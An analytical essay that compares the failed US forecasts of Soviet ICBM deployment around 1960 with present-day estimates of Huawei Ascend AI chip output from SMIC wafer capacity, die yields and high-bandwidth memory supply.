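| Two plants: missiles on launchers | 35 | 200 | 350 | 450 |

Nobody had seen either plant. The agencies introduced these figures as an example, but a few paragraphs later they adopted them as their forecast of the probable Soviet programme, with 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961.

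The forecasters connected the two factories with Soviet aims by starting with the numbers of missiles and then checking whether they would serve those aims. They calculated that 140 missiles would give the Soviets 55% to 85% assurance of severely damaging the American bomber bases, and that 200 would give them 70% to 95%. They then judged that Soviet planners would regard either force as a substantial deterrent, but almost any force of about that size would have passed this test.

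An earlier version of the estimate also suggests that the calculation of Soviet needs had little effect on the forecast. In the CIA's advance copy of the conclusions, also titled *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies thought that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of destroying the bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The final version changed this range to 225 to 470, but the forecast was 140 to 200 in both versions.

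The Army and Navy expected the true figure for mid-1961 to be near the low end of the range, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force expected it to be near the high end. In effect, they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had one unseen factory or two.

The Air Force disagreed more strongly about later years. Its intelligence chief believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it with acceptable losses. He forecast 185 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, 385 in mid-1962, 640 in mid-1963 and, in the advance copy, 880 in mid-1964. The dispute persisted even though, as he noted, everyone agreed that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capability to build such a force.

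### From missiles to launchers

NIE 11-8-59 found that missiles made up only 10% to 15% of the initial cost of an operational missile force. Launch facilities, including guidance stations, fuel stores and housing, accounted for about 75%. A protected launcher and its facilities cost $11 million to $12 million.

The whole programme would cost 30 to 40 billion roubles by mid-1963. That was less than 1% of Soviet national output a year, though more than half of what the Soviet Union planned to invest each year in its iron and steel industry. The agencies concluded that the pace would be limited by the physical work of building launch sites and ground equipment and training crews in a short time, rather than by money.

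They therefore mainly counted launchers rather than missiles. A missile without a launcher could not be fired in a first salvo, and the number of launchers was a simple measure of everything else a missile unit needed.

The change from counting missiles to counting launchers makes the fall from 500 missiles to a forecast of 140 to 200 launchers look steeper than it was. In 1957 the agencies had imagined the 500 missiles at 50 sites with five launchers each, or 250 launchers in all.

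Analysts could also look for launchers. A missile plant could be any one of many large factories in a Soviet city, but a launch site for the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, would be hard to miss. The missile weighed about 500,000 pounds, was twice as bulky as the American Atlas, and probably had to travel by rail. Each one needed enough propellant to fill at least five large tank cars. In the forecast with two factories, the Soviets would have needed up to 100 launchers under construction at once in the second half of 1960.

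### The search for launch sites

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying ICBMs. It could confirm only one launch site, the test range. It rated none of the others as probable and four as possible, including Plesetsk in the north-west.

Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missile branch, used information from US contractors to work out what a programme of 500 missiles should look like from outside. Parkinson and Potter report that he expected it to involve hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. The U-2 spy plane had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, so CIA analysts could explain why they hadn't seen any particular site. They found it much harder to explain why there was no trace of so many workers.

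The best chance of an early answer was lost on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 before it could photograph Plesetsk and another suspected missile site, Yur'ya. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union then stopped.

In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast. NIE 11-8-60, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, set out three illustrative programmes, which would give the Soviets 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose 200, the Director of Central Intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

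In June 1961 the agencies still believed that the Soviets had 50 to 100 operational launchers. Because this was an estimate of current forces, they could no longer blame an error on later Soviet decisions. In NIE 11-8-61, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they traced production to a few large factories in Kuybyshev but could not say which one was making the missile. They calculated that a single large factory, at 10 to 15 missiles a month, would have built 200 to 300 by then, leaving 125 to 200 for military units after tests and other uses.

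They estimated the number of launchers without relying on this calculation, by assuming that the Soviets were bringing 50 to 100 into service each year. They thought this rate consistent with their "sense of the current tempo" of the programme. The Army and Navy, which estimated that the Soviets had "a few" launchers, replied that the evidence showed only that the Soviets could reach such a rate.

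The Army and Navy argued that a large programme for such a big missile would have been visible, and that an intensive search had not found even one probable operational site. They also said that the Soviets usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or while building the first operational one. Work on a trial site for the ICBM had not appeared there until 1960, so it was unlikely that many operational sites were already finished.

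The Air Force estimated at least 120 launchers and blamed the lack of evidence on Soviet secrecy and poor coverage. Its intelligence chief counted six areas with reasonably good evidence of deployment and about 20 more under consideration. He said that if some of these proved wrong, others would undoubtedly turn up to replace them, so by that reasoning ruling out a site could never count against his estimate.

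Parkinson and Potter say that such dissents served each service's short-term interests. The Air Force ran the American bomber and ICBM forces, so it could use a large Soviet threat to argue for money that might otherwise go to the Army or Navy. These interests are a reason to distrust both sides, but the Army and Navy still had the better argument.

### The collapse of the forecast

The agencies cut their estimate again in September 1961, to between 10 and 25 launchers. CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) sets out several new kinds of evidence that they had.

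The most important evidence came from Corona, an American satellite that had returned its first usable photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had identified three ICBM complexes, including Yur'ya, all still under construction. They now believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs.

With that much coverage, failing to find finished bases became strong evidence. If ten finished complexes had been scattered at random, and the agencies had good coverage of exactly half the suitable territory, the chance that all ten lay in the other half would have been about one in a thousand.

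The launch pads at the new complexes also resembled a pair at Tyuratam that the Soviets had apparently designed for a smaller missile. That missile was still in testing and had failed often in the first half of 1961. Even finished complexes would probably be unusable until the missile was ready.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the United States and Britain, supported this picture. In the spring of 1961 he told his handlers that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent, but warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. The agencies had mentioned similar information from secret sources in a footnote in NIE 11-8-61, but had not lowered their estimate to a few launchers because of it.

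The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a small number of SS-6s, because the missile was too cumbersome, and to develop a better one quickly. If that date is right, the decision came before the agencies' forecast of 140 to 200. NIE 11-8-63, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), reported that the Soviets had deployed the SS-6 on only four launchers, all at one complex.

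The forecast for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times the actual total of four. That total excludes two large pads at the test range that could also fire the SS-6, but including them would make little difference.

The agencies based their new forecast for mid-1963 on counts of construction sites, and it was much better. They assumed eight launchers at each complex. For the low figure, they assumed six complexes under construction, two more begun by the end of the year and about ten launchers already in service, for a total of 74, which they rounded to 75. For the high figure, they assumed eight complexes under construction, four more to come and 25 existing launchers, for a total of 121, which they rounded to 125. Parkinson and Potter put the actual number at 91.

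| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 (the Director's choice) | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | no separate figure |
| Actual launchers | 91 | | |

The September forecast was easier because it covered a shorter period. But its main advantage was that once a government starts building a launch complex, it has already decided to deploy missiles there. Analysts who see the work also know roughly when it can finish. The forecast's range was also wide enough to hold when the Soviets unexpectedly interrupted their deployment programme in the summer and autumn of 1962.

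Meanwhile the Soviets were deploying many more medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In August 1960 the agencies forecast 250 launchers for these in mid-1963, based on a calculation of how many missiles the Soviets would need to hit Western bases in a first salvo. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions, including some for a newer missile with a longer range. The agencies wrote that year that they still had difficulty understanding why the Soviets had built so many. Calculating what the Soviets needed was no more reliable for these missiles than for ICBMs, but here the resulting forecast was too low.

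### Capability or prediction?

One defence of the early estimates is that they described what the Soviets could do, and readers mistook this for a forecast of what the Soviets would do. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon outnumber the United States three to one in missiles. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told a congressional committee that there was no missile gap. Gates explained that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. A week later the Director of Central Intelligence, Allen Dulles, told senators that the new estimate also reflected better evidence.

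The defence is strongest for the 1958 estimate, which included a plain warning that the numbers were arbitrary. It is weaker for the special estimate of 1957. In that estimate, the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, defined "substantial" as 500 missiles, and said how soon the Soviets could reach that number. A reader would reasonably have taken these statements together as a prediction of 500 missiles within a few years.

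The defence fails for the estimates of 1960 and 1961. The agencies wrote that the "probable" Soviet programme would result in 140 to 200 launchers, and they gave "most likely" numbers for 1962 and 1963. In June 1961 they also estimated the number of launchers they believed already existed.

It is also uncertain how accurately the estimates described Soviet capability, because the Soviets never tried to put 500 missiles in place by 1961 or 1962. But the agencies probably underestimated how long the sites would take to build. In 1957 they allowed 9 to 15 months for a simple site above ground, and in February 1960 only 6 to 9 months for an unprotected launcher. By September 1961 they had evidence that even one of the simpler complexes, with eight launchers, took at least two years.

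Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, proposed in June 1961 that the agencies publish estimates of both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. He argued that policymakers needed to know which possibilities they could safely exclude, especially when the evidence was poor. His own figures were 200 launchers at most and probably 75 to 125. Publishing both would have distinguished the ceiling from the forecast, but his forecast was even further from the truth than the main estimate of 50 to 100.

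## How is a number of AI chips worked out from SMIC's wafers?

SMIC gives outside analysts far more information than the Soviet missile industry did. It publishes quarterly results, its executives take questions from investors, and anyone can buy a Huawei phone and cut open the chip inside. But SMIC's reported capacity covers everything it makes, from power-management parts to AI processors, so analysts have to estimate how much of it belongs to the 7nm-class processes used for AI chips.

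### Capacity

In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC could process about 1.097 million wafers a month, according to AnySilicon. That figure is in 8-inch equivalents, but SMIC makes its advanced chips on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so it equals about 488,000 12-inch wafers a month. Estimates of SMIC's 7nm-class capacity range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 of these, or roughly 4% to 10% of the total, so the company's accounts can't rule any of them out.

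Growth in SMIC's total capacity is not much more informative than the total itself. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expected the company to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity during 2026. By most estimates, that would be enough to double its 7nm-class capacity, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* suggests the new capacity will go to older processes.

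Analysts therefore also track purchases of chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese chipmakers rushing to order years' worth of equipment after a new US export control and before Japan and the Netherlands adopt matching rules, which can take six months or never happen. China accounts for well over 40% of revenue at many key Japanese suppliers.

Equipment orders can make capacity look larger than it is, because a production line needs every machine in the sequence. Zhao told investors that SMIC had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of it might not form production lines in 2026. Orders also don't show which chips a machine will make. Patel and colleagues note that the NXT:1980, a lithography machine that the Dutch company ASML may still sell to some SMIC plants, can print 7nm-class chips as well as older ones.

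The same machines can handle different numbers of wafers depending on the manufacturing process. SMIC has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several steps. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, the newest of SMIC's 7nm-class processes. They found that its tightest layer of wiring was about 19% finer than on the previous process, N+2, and that SMIC had apparently needed quadruple patterning to print it. Because extra steps take machine time, a line switched from N+2 to N+3 without added machines would probably produce fewer wafers.

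The published figures differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and colleagues modelled installed capacity at SMIC and called their figures conservative. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relays a Japanese newspaper's figures for the whole country's output, along with a target. Tom's Hardware reports a third set from the bank UBS.

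| Wafers a month | Date | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 (Nikkei) | Early 2026 | Reported output of 7nm- and 5nm-class chips, all of China |
| 45,000 (Patel and colleagues) | End of 2025 | Modelled installed capacity, SMIC |
| 60,000, then 80,000 (Patel and colleagues) | 2026, then 2027 | Forecast of installed capacity, SMIC |
| 30,000–50,000, then 50,000–60,000 or more (UBS) | 2025, then 2026 | "Capacity expansion" at several advanced plants |
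| 100,000 (Nikkei) | 2027 or early 2028 | Target, all of China |
| 150,000–160,000 (UBS) | End of 2027 | Target, all of China |

The UBS wording is ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reads the 30,000 to 50,000 as existing capacity and takes it to cover 28nm-class processes as well as finer ones, which would leave well under that for 7nm. But the literal meaning is capacity that the plants would add, and this fits the target better. Adding 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in each of the next two years would bring China close to 150,000. If the figures were total capacity instead, capacity would have to almost triple during 2027 to reach the target.

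None of the figures comes from someone who counted wafers as they entered production, though Nikkei's present-day figure comes closest because it refers to output. The targets show what Chinese planners want. US analysts in the 1950s would have valued the same information about Soviet bombers, but targets are weak evidence of future capacity. In August 2025 TrendForce relayed a *Financial Times* report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. A few days later, Patel and colleagues forecast an increase of only a third.

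Utilisation is easier to estimate. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), and was aiming for 95%. Channel Insider reports that SMIC's managers regard about 95% as the practical maximum, because research, engineering and new-product testing use the rest. These figures are for the whole company. The 7nm-class lines probably lose more capacity to engineering work, since SMIC is still developing those processes, but nobody has published a figure for them.

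Timing makes a bigger difference. The bank JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A similar process takes about three months at TSMC. Epoch AI assumes five months.

An eight-month delay means the chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between May 2025 and April 2026. Suppose capacity rises steadily from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 at the end of 2026, and had been rising at the same rate before. It would have averaged about 42,500 wafers a month over those twelve months. An analyst who multiplied 60,000 by twelve would overestimate the supply of wafers for that year's chips by about 40%.

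### Who gets the wafers

Huawei's Kirin phone processors were the first large use of SMIC's 7nm-class lines, and their sales allow a rough check on the capacity estimates. In October 2026 Huawei announced that it had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. A recent Kirin has an area of about 137 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 460. If 70% of them work, as Epoch AI assumes, each wafer yields about 320 good chips. A hundred million chips would then take about 310,000 wafers, or roughly 8,000 a month since Huawei resumed Kirin production in August 2023.

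That is a three-year average, and it assumes that every product contains one chip of this size. If yields were nearer 50% for most of the period, the phones used about 11,500 wafers a month. They may soon use more, because the newest Kirin, the 9050, stacks parts of its circuitry in two layers. Each phone therefore needs extra silicon, and a defect in one layer can waste a good layer joined to it.

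For the Ascends, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that SMIC would process 7,000 AI-chip wafers a month in 2025 and at most 18,000 by 2027. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, took these numbers from a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media, without the reasoning behind them. A separate estimate by Patel and colleagues implies a similar number for 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs, which have two dies each, and almost half a million older 910Bs, which have one, or about 2.5 million dies in total. At Morgan Stanley's rates of 78 dies to a wafer and a 30% yield, SMIC would have needed about 8,900 wafers a month.

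Cambricon wants to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its output in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that up to 300,000 of these would be large Siyuan 590 and 690 processors, and that only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies work. At that yield, 300,000 Siyuan processors would need about 1,600 wafers a month if each used one die as large as the 910C's, or about 3,100 if each used two. Other Chinese designers, including Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads, are also trying to sell AI chips, and Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity.

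For 2025, the phones and the Ascends together come to 15,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, and Cambricon's smaller output would add perhaps another thousand. The total is close to Nikkei's figure of just under 20,000. Patel and colleagues' figure of 45,000 is for the end of 2025. Even allowing for SMIC's lower capacity earlier in the year, it would leave about half of the wafers with no obvious customer.

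Several things could explain the gap. Huawei's phone sales may have grown, which would make the three-year average too low for 2025. SMIC may use many advanced wafers for development. Yields may also be lower than Morgan Stanley and Epoch AI assume. If both yields were half as high, the same number of chips would take twice as many wafers, or more than 30,000. Still, the calculation gives some reason to prefer the lower figure for wafers that SMIC turned into products, and to treat 45,000 as an estimate of the lines' capacity.

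SMIC's financial results give little help in working out how its wafers are divided among different chips. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports Zhao saying that demand for AI-related chips grew faster than expected and that SMIC shifted capacity towards Chinese customers. But the AI-related chips he named were power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers. These go into AI servers alongside processors such as Ascends, and SMIC can make many of them on older lines, so his remark is not evidence about Ascend output.

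The division can also change without new construction. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC makes Oppo's and Xiaomi's phone processors, so SMIC does not have to supply the whole Chinese phone market. They also believe Huawei gets its server processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's wafers for Ascends. SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another chipmaker, Hua Hong. Hua Hong may process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

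### Dies per wafer

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some of each wafer is wasted at the edge. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

*N* = π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *A* the area of one die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second term is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is roughly the number of dies that the edge cuts off.

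According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 80 dies for the 910C and 143 for the 950. The true numbers should be slightly lower, because the formula ignores the wafer's unusable rim and the narrow gaps left for the saw. Morgan Stanley gives 78 dies for the 910C, which suggests that the error is small.

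We can also use the formula to catch mistakes in published numbers. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, including defective ones. They probably meant millions a year, which would fit their other figures.

### Yield and the size of the die

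The simplest model of yield treats defects as points that fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If there are on average *D* defects per square centimetre, a die of area *A* has on average *AD* of them. The number on any one die follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that a die has none is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

The yield therefore falls exponentially as the die gets larger. The table works through both Ascends with an assumed 0.138 defects per square centimetre:

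| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Wafer area ÷ die area | 106 | 177 |
| Dies lost at the edge | 26 | 33 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Average defects per die | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Yield | 40% | 58% |
| Good dies per wafer | 32 | 82 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 16 | 41 |

SMIC would get about 2.6 times as many chips from each wafer by making the 950 instead of the 910C, before packaging losses. Most of the gain comes from using less silicon in each chip, but the higher yield accounts for a factor of 1.44. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the smaller dies, because Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950 than it did for the 910C.

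Counting chips overstates the gain, because each 950 die is smaller than a 910C die. The 82 good 950 dies total about 32,800 square millimetres, against 21,300 for the 32 good 910C dies. The wafer therefore gives 2.6 times as many chips but only about 1.5 times as much working silicon.

Dividing the good dies by two, as in the last row of the table, also assumes that the factory tests its dies first and pairs only good ones. In that case, 32 good dies make 16 chips. If it paired untested dies, both dies in a 910C would work only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the 40 pairs from a wafer would give about six working chips.

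The two chips probably don't have the same defect density either. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, which is newer than the N+2 process it has used for the 910C and needs more patterning. Ahmad and Wagner write that N+3 is less mature than TSMC's comparable process. But a wafer of 950s would still give more chips than a wafer of 910Cs as long as N+3 had fewer than 0.37 defects per square centimetre, which is 2.7 times the assumed density. The smaller die is therefore probably the better choice even on a considerably worse process.

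Real defects tend to cluster, which helps the manufacturer, since several defects on one die spoil only that die. Engineers often allow for this with the formula *Y* = (1 + *AD* ÷ α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2 and the same 0.138 defects per square centimetre, the yields rise modestly, to 47% for the 910C and 61% for the 950. Clustering matters much more when an analyst uses the yield of a small die to estimate that of a large one. Epoch AI's estimate that yield falls from 70% on a Kirin to 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die matches the Poisson formula. With α = 2, the same evidence would give the larger die a yield of 22%, or almost twice as many good dies.

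### The yields that analysts report

The assumed 0.138 defects per square centimetre is not a measurement. It is the density that gives the 910C's die a yield of 40%, the top of the 20% to 40% range that Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, reports for SMIC. Hart does not name a source for the range. The other published yields are also second-hand, and they refer to different products:

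| Yield | Product | Origin | Defects per cm² it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | Ascend 910C | Unnamed, relayed by Hart | 0.24–0.14 |
| 30% in 2025 | Ascend 910B | Morgan Stanley, relayed by Zafar | 0.18 |
| 70% by 2027 | Ascend 910B | Morgan Stanley, relayed by Zafar | 0.05 |
| About 20% | Cambricon's largest dies | Bloomberg, relayed by Tom's Hardware | Unknown without the die size |
| 70% | Kirin phone chip | Assumption by Epoch AI | 0.26 |
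| 50% by 2030, 75% by 2035 | SMIC, product not given | Goldman Sachs, relayed by Hart | Unknown without the die size |

The last column uses the Poisson formula with die areas of 665 square millimetres for the Ascends and 137 for the Kirin. A 70% yield on phone chips is consistent with a 20% yield on Ascends because both imply nearly the same defect density.

Hart compares the 20% to 40% yield with yields of more than 90% at leading chipmakers on mature processes. For dies as large as the 910C's, a 90% yield would require about 0.016 defects per square centimetre, and the defect density in the example is almost nine times higher. The 90% figure probably refers to much smaller chips, so SMIC's disadvantage may be less extreme than the comparison suggests.

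The yield forecasts are hard to reconcile. Morgan Stanley expected 70% on a large Ascend die by 2027, while Goldman Sachs, in August 2026, expected SMIC to reach 50% by 2030. Goldman may have had a larger die or a newer process in mind. If both banks meant roughly the same thing, they disagree by several years about when SMIC will solve its main yield problem.

A reported yield also depends on what the factory counts as a good chip. The Cambricon figure counts dies as failures if they missed their speed or voltage targets, as well as if they had defects. Some of these dies could still be sold as slower or cheaper products. An AI die contains many copies of the same computing unit, so a designer can plan to sell dies with a few units switched off. Under a looser standard, the same wafer has a higher yield, but the chips are worth less.

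No one has published a measured yield for the Ascend 950. TechInsights analysts who had examined a Kirin made on N+3 judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that the process would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields on such large dies would be low. Two months later, the firm's *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies with advanced packaging would allow Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

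By then Huawei had begun mass-producing the 950PR, the first version of the 950, and was reportedly aiming to make about 750,000 of them in 2026. That is some evidence against the March judgment, but it doesn't prove that the yield was good. Huawei might be willing to throw away most of the dies on a wafer, because customers are waiting and have few foreign chips to buy instead. Even at a 20% yield, each wafer would give 14 working 950 chips, so making 750,000 in a year would take about 4,500 wafers a month. SMIC could supply that many on any of the capacity estimates.

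### Which factor matters most

The range of plausible values for each factor shows how far it can move the result on its own:

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, wafers a month | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 |
| Utilisation | 85% | 95% | 1.1 |
| Share of 45,000 wafers that goes to Ascends | 16% (7,000) | 44% (20,000) | 2.9 |
| Design, chips per wafer | 16 (910C) | 41 (950) | 2.6 |
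| Yield of the 910C's dies | 20% | 40% | 2 |

The allocation to Ascends has the widest range. Its low end is Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2025, and its high end is the most that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would need. The low figure for utilisation is a guess, but even a large error in it would matter little compared with the other factors.

The choice of chip matters almost as much as allocation, and it also affects how uncertain the yield is. Between defect densities of 0.138 and 0.24 per square centimetre, the yield of the 910C's die varies by a factor of two, but the yield of the 950's die varies by only 1.5. As Huawei moves to smaller dies, a mistake about SMIC's defect density will change the estimate less.

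Capacity can affect the number of AI chips more than the table shows if SMIC serves its phone customers first. If phones use 8,000 wafers a month, a capacity of 20,000 leaves 12,000 for everything else, while a capacity of 50,000 leaves 42,000. The larger capacity is 2.5 times the smaller, but it leaves 3.5 times as many wafers available for AI chips.

An analyst can avoid part of this problem by estimating the number of Ascend wafers directly, as Morgan Stanley apparently did. The bank forecasts that from 2025 to 2027 AI-chip wafers will increase by a factor of 2.6 and yield by a factor of 2.3. Because the two multiply, the number of good dies would rise sixfold, from about 160,000 a month to almost a million.

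Under the most pessimistic assumptions, 7,000 wafers a month of 910Cs at a 20% yield would give enough dies for about 670,000 chips a year. Under the most optimistic, 20,000 wafers a month of 950s at a 58% yield would give enough for 9.8 million, almost fifteen times as many. None of the assumptions behind either figure is absurd.

Much of that range depends on whether Huawei moves wafers from phones to AI chips, which it could decide to do fairly quickly. If it used the 8,000 or so wafers a month that go into its phones for the 950 instead, at a 58% yield, SMIC could make dies for another 3.9 million AI chips a year. Like the Soviet plants that built Badgers, this capacity already exists and could go to the product that worries the other side. SMIC would not need a new building, but Huawei would still have to find memory and packaging for all those dies.

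## What else must be in place before a die becomes a usable AI chip?

To make an Ascend chip, Huawei has to combine two working dies with memory in one package, and the finished chip may appear most of a year after SMIC starts processing the wafer. Some of the dies in Huawei's chips did not come from SMIC.

### What high-bandwidth memory does

A processor can calculate only with numbers it has received from memory. When a language model generates an answer, the processor reads the model's parameters repeatedly as the text grows, so faster memory lets it produce answers faster. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, has up to 144 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can read 4,000 GB a second, enough to read all of its memory about 28 times a second. The 950PR has 128 GB of slower memory and could read all of it 12 or 13 times a second.

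HBM is fast because it sits close to the processor and connects to it through thousands of fine copper wires in a slab of silicon called an interposer.

Epoch AI gives the memory of each Ascend and the size of the stacks, from which the number of stacks follows:

| Chip | Memory | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 4 of 16 GB |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 of 16 GB |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 4 of 24 GB |
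| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 4 of 36 GB |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | Probably none |

Huawei's old stock of high-bandwidth memory is mostly 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an early generation. Huawei can use these stacks to make more 910Cs, but they are too small and too slow for the newer 950DT.

### The foreign stock

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips up to 2025 came from abroad. The US government announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between those dates, and that China obtained 13 million from all suppliers.

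Chinese buyers had more than those few weeks to prepare, because the plan had leaked to Bloomberg that August, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in early 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who said Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of its expected production.

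At eight stacks each, 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, the number that Patel and colleagues give. But this assumes that every package works and that Huawei gets every stack. Epoch AI allowed for both problems when it estimated how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It produced 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
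- Only 80% of packages worked, so these chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would go into 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

The result is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stacks because it is a small difference between two large estimates. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it could make only another 150,000 910Cs, compared with another 410,000 if it received 90%.

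### The forecast of two million stacks

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock of foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. They forecast that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

At eight stacks per chip, two million memory stacks are enough for 250,000 chips. The upper figure of 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks, so it probably reflects some uncertainty in CXMT's output. Neither figure seems to account for packaging failures. If a quarter of the packages failed, two million stacks would give about 190,000 working chips.

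The forecast changed as others repeated it. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the forecast as 2.2 million stacks and 250,000 to 400,000 chips. That is too few stacks for the upper figure if the chips are 910Cs, since 400,000 of them would need 3.2 million.

CXMT could process more than 250,000 wafers of memory a month, and Patel and colleagues thought that less than half of that could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But CXMT had not yet installed the equipment needed to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. An analyst who looked only at its wafer capacity would have overestimated its HBM output many times over, just as with SMIC and the Ascend.

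### Memory supply in 2026

CXMT started 2026 without HBM in mass production. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed the delay to technical barriers and to rules that favoured Chinese suppliers. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported that CXMT had put off HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, until the second half of the year. JHICC, a smaller Chinese company, was making HBM2E, but mainly for testing and niche uses.

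CXMT's plans were much larger than its output. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that CXMT plans to switch 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM3 and to begin mass production by the end of 2026. Epoch AI uses an estimate from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, of half that amount, 30,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

Wafer counts are also a poor guide to the number of working stacks. At the end of October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who put CXMT's yield on HBM3E, an improved HBM3, at 20% to 30%. South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader, gets about 70%. If everything else is equal, CXMT therefore needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers to make the same number of working stacks.

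Stacking makes yields fall quickly. Suppose the figures refer to complete stacks of eight memory dies, and one bad layer ruins the stack. A 25% yield then means each layer succeeds 84% of the time, since 0.84⁸ is about 0.25. A 70% yield requires 96%. If CXMT improved from 84% to 90% per layer, its yield would rise to 43%, giving it about 70% more stacks from the same wafers. Its HBM output could therefore rise quickly without any new construction.

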